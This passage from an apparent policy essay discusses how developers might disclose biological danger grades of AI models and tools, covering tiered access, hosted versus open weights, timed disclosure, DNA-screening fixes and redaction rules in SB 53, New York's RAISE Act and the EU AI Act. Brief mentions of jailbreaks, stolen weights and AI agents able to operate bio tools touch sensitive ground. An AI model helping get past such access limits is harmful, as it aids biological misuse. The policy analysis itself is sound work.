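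For this to work, the developer has to decide which answers each kind of user may get. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* separates questions that models should refuse for everyone from 149 questions about research with possible misuses, which models should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers. Another 144 questions are harmless, and models should always answer them. A model that refused all the harmless questions would look very safe on a test that only counted refusals, but it would be useless to biologists.

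Under this policy, a label helps the misuser very little, because he learns that a model is dangerous but can't use its dangerous capabilities. The administrator still gets the whole warning. This seems the best option for case A. Its main weakness is that the access limits may fail if someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak.

#### Managed access to biological tools

Carter and Butchello propose access limits for biological AI tools, which rarely have any. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and held a workshop in September 2025. Their framework, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has four risk levels. Developers would fully and openly release only tools at level 1, the lowest. Users of tools at higher levels would have to show that they are legitimate, and the checks would get stricter with each level.

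How much a developer releases matters, as does who receives it. A biological tool consists of code, training data and weights. Anyone with the code and weights has the full tool and can remove any guardrails. With enough computing power, someone who has the code and training data can train an equivalent. Holding back only the weights may achieve little when training doesn't take much computing power. Epoch AI reports that developers have shared the training data for 46% of the models in its database.

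As a compromise, Carter and Butchello prefer hosting the tool on a server. Users send requests and get results without holding the weights, so the developer can monitor use and keep the guardrails in place. This control lets the developer apply the checks for a lower risk level, so a researcher at a small institute who couldn't pass the checks for a download might still get hosted access. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that hosting, with a basic check on users, could also keep out AI agents like those in RAND's tests, which could find and operate such tools.

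Hosting costs money and most of these tools come from universities, so Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow the framework. They also want platforms to make tools easy to discover, but a platform that lists a tool and requires extensive checks in effect publishes the tool's danger grade. That seems acceptable if the tool is available nowhere else, though a misuser might then look for an unrestricted tool with similar functions.

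The framework can do little about tools that are already public. Eight of the 13 Red tools in the Global Risk Index are fully open source, and as Carter and Butchello acknowledge, developers can't withdraw them. If a public label named one of those eight, no access limit would stop misusers from getting it. For a new tool, a developer can limit access before naming it publicly, so case C needs one policy for tools already released and another for new ones.

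Open-weight general models fall between the two. Once a developer posts the weights, it can no longer limit access, even if its website restricts permitted use. A developer could instead offer the model only through its own service until it has tested the dangerous capabilities, and then decide whether to release the weights. Until it does, the model belongs in case A.

### Telling responders first

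A developer can also give responders the information first and everyone else the same information later, a practice software makers are used to. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, usually gives the maker 90 days to write a patch before publishing the details.

For an AI danger grade, the period of secrecy has a natural limit, because open-weight models catch up. If small responders need a certain time to prepare, then

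longest private period = lag of open-weight models − preparation time

Suppose the lag is four months, the lower end of AISI's range, and the hospital's administrator needs three months to speed up her patching and practise restoring her backups. The developer can then keep the grade private for at most one month after the closed model appears. With a seven-month lag, it can wait up to four months. A 90-day delay, like the one used for software vulnerabilities, would leave her only one month to prepare with a four-month lag.

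A short private period can still do a lot of good because it lets the makers of browsers and operating systems repair flaws that the new model finds, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Every hospital that installs the updates benefits, even if nobody there has heard of the model. The scattered responders get the public warning a few weeks later than they might have, but some of the patches are ready to install by then.

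#### A case from DNA screening

Timed release has also worked in biology when there was a flaw to fix. Zakaria describes how Microsoft researchers found weaknesses in the software that DNA synthesis firms use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers worked with screening providers on fixes before publishing their study in *Science* in October 2025.

Some of the study's data and tools would still have helped someone get past the screening. According to Carter and Butchello, Microsoft therefore arranged tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, so that only approved applicants can get the sensitive material. The public still learned that the problem existed, and the organizations that run the screening received fixes.

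This is the most encouraging precedent for case C. No software patch can protect people from an unknown pathogen used as a weapon, but a misuser who needs made-to-order DNA has to get the order past a screening program, and programmers can improve that program. A coordinator could withhold the name of a hazardous tool until the screening firms had tested their software against its output. Any fixes would reach only the firms that install them, and some firms may not screen orders at all.

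If the danger lies somewhere that no gatekeeper controls, the defences may never be ready, and a plan to publish once they are could become permanent secrecy without anyone having decided on it. Setting a review date at the start, say one year ahead, would at least force somebody to reconsider the reasons for secrecy. It would also give outsiders a chance to correct a mistaken grade, which was difficult to do with the supposed new botulinum toxin.

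The developer of an open-weight model can do the equivalent by delaying the release of the weights. It lets testers and defenders use the model first, announces the grade, and posts the weights after the administrator has had her three months. But a rival may release a similar model in the meantime, so a developer that delays alone would lose users and might gain defenders very little time.

### What the law lets publishers leave out

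All these designs depend on someone being allowed to withhold part of the information. American state law and European law handle this differently.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can do so safely, and to keep the full text for five years. A developer could therefore publish a high biology grade but leave out the test results that show which tasks the model does best.

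The developer decides what to remove, at least at first. It can legitimately cite public safety when it removes a dangerous detail, but it can also use that reason to hide an embarrassing one, and readers can't tell which it has done. The five-year rule helps only if somebody later demands to see the original.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 allowed similar redactions in a developer's published safety protocol, including for public safety risks that the developer could reasonably predict. But on request, the developer had to show the state's attorney general or homeland-security division the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. New York later amended the act to follow California's more closely. The earlier version seems better on this point, because an official who can read the full text can judge whether the developer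 had a good reason for each redaction.

In the European Union, Article 52 of the AI Act lets the European Commission protect business secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk, but contains no explicit exception for security. However, Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect public and national security interests when they handle information obtained under the Act.

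Article 78 may not allow the Commission to leave a model off the list. Article 52 requires it to publish one, and a list with secret omissions would hardly meet that requirement. Article 78 probably covers the information behind each entry, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it publish summaries of their safety reports where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards.

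The table compares the three on the points that matter for a danger label.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | EU AI Act, Article 52 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety protocol | Names of models with systemic risk |
| Stated grounds for leaving something out | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, other laws | Intellectual property, confidential business information, trade secrets |
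| Who decides | The developer | The developer | The Commission |
| Who can see the rest | The developer, which keeps it for five years | Two state authorities, on request | The Commission, for what developers have submitted |

Article 52 has no security exception, which would matter if the EU extended its list of mostly famous models to biological tools. The largest training run that Epoch AI reports for a biology model used about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that makes a model "frontier" in California. *California SB 53* (2025) says that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require additional legislation.

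Lowering the computing thresholds would cover the biological tools, but it would also cover a vast number of harmless models and put the names of the dangerous tools on public lists. A law for these tools would have to be based on capability, as RAND's index is. It would also need an explicit right to keep a tool's name off the public list, and a duty to give that name to hosting sites and anyone else who controls a step that a misuser needs.
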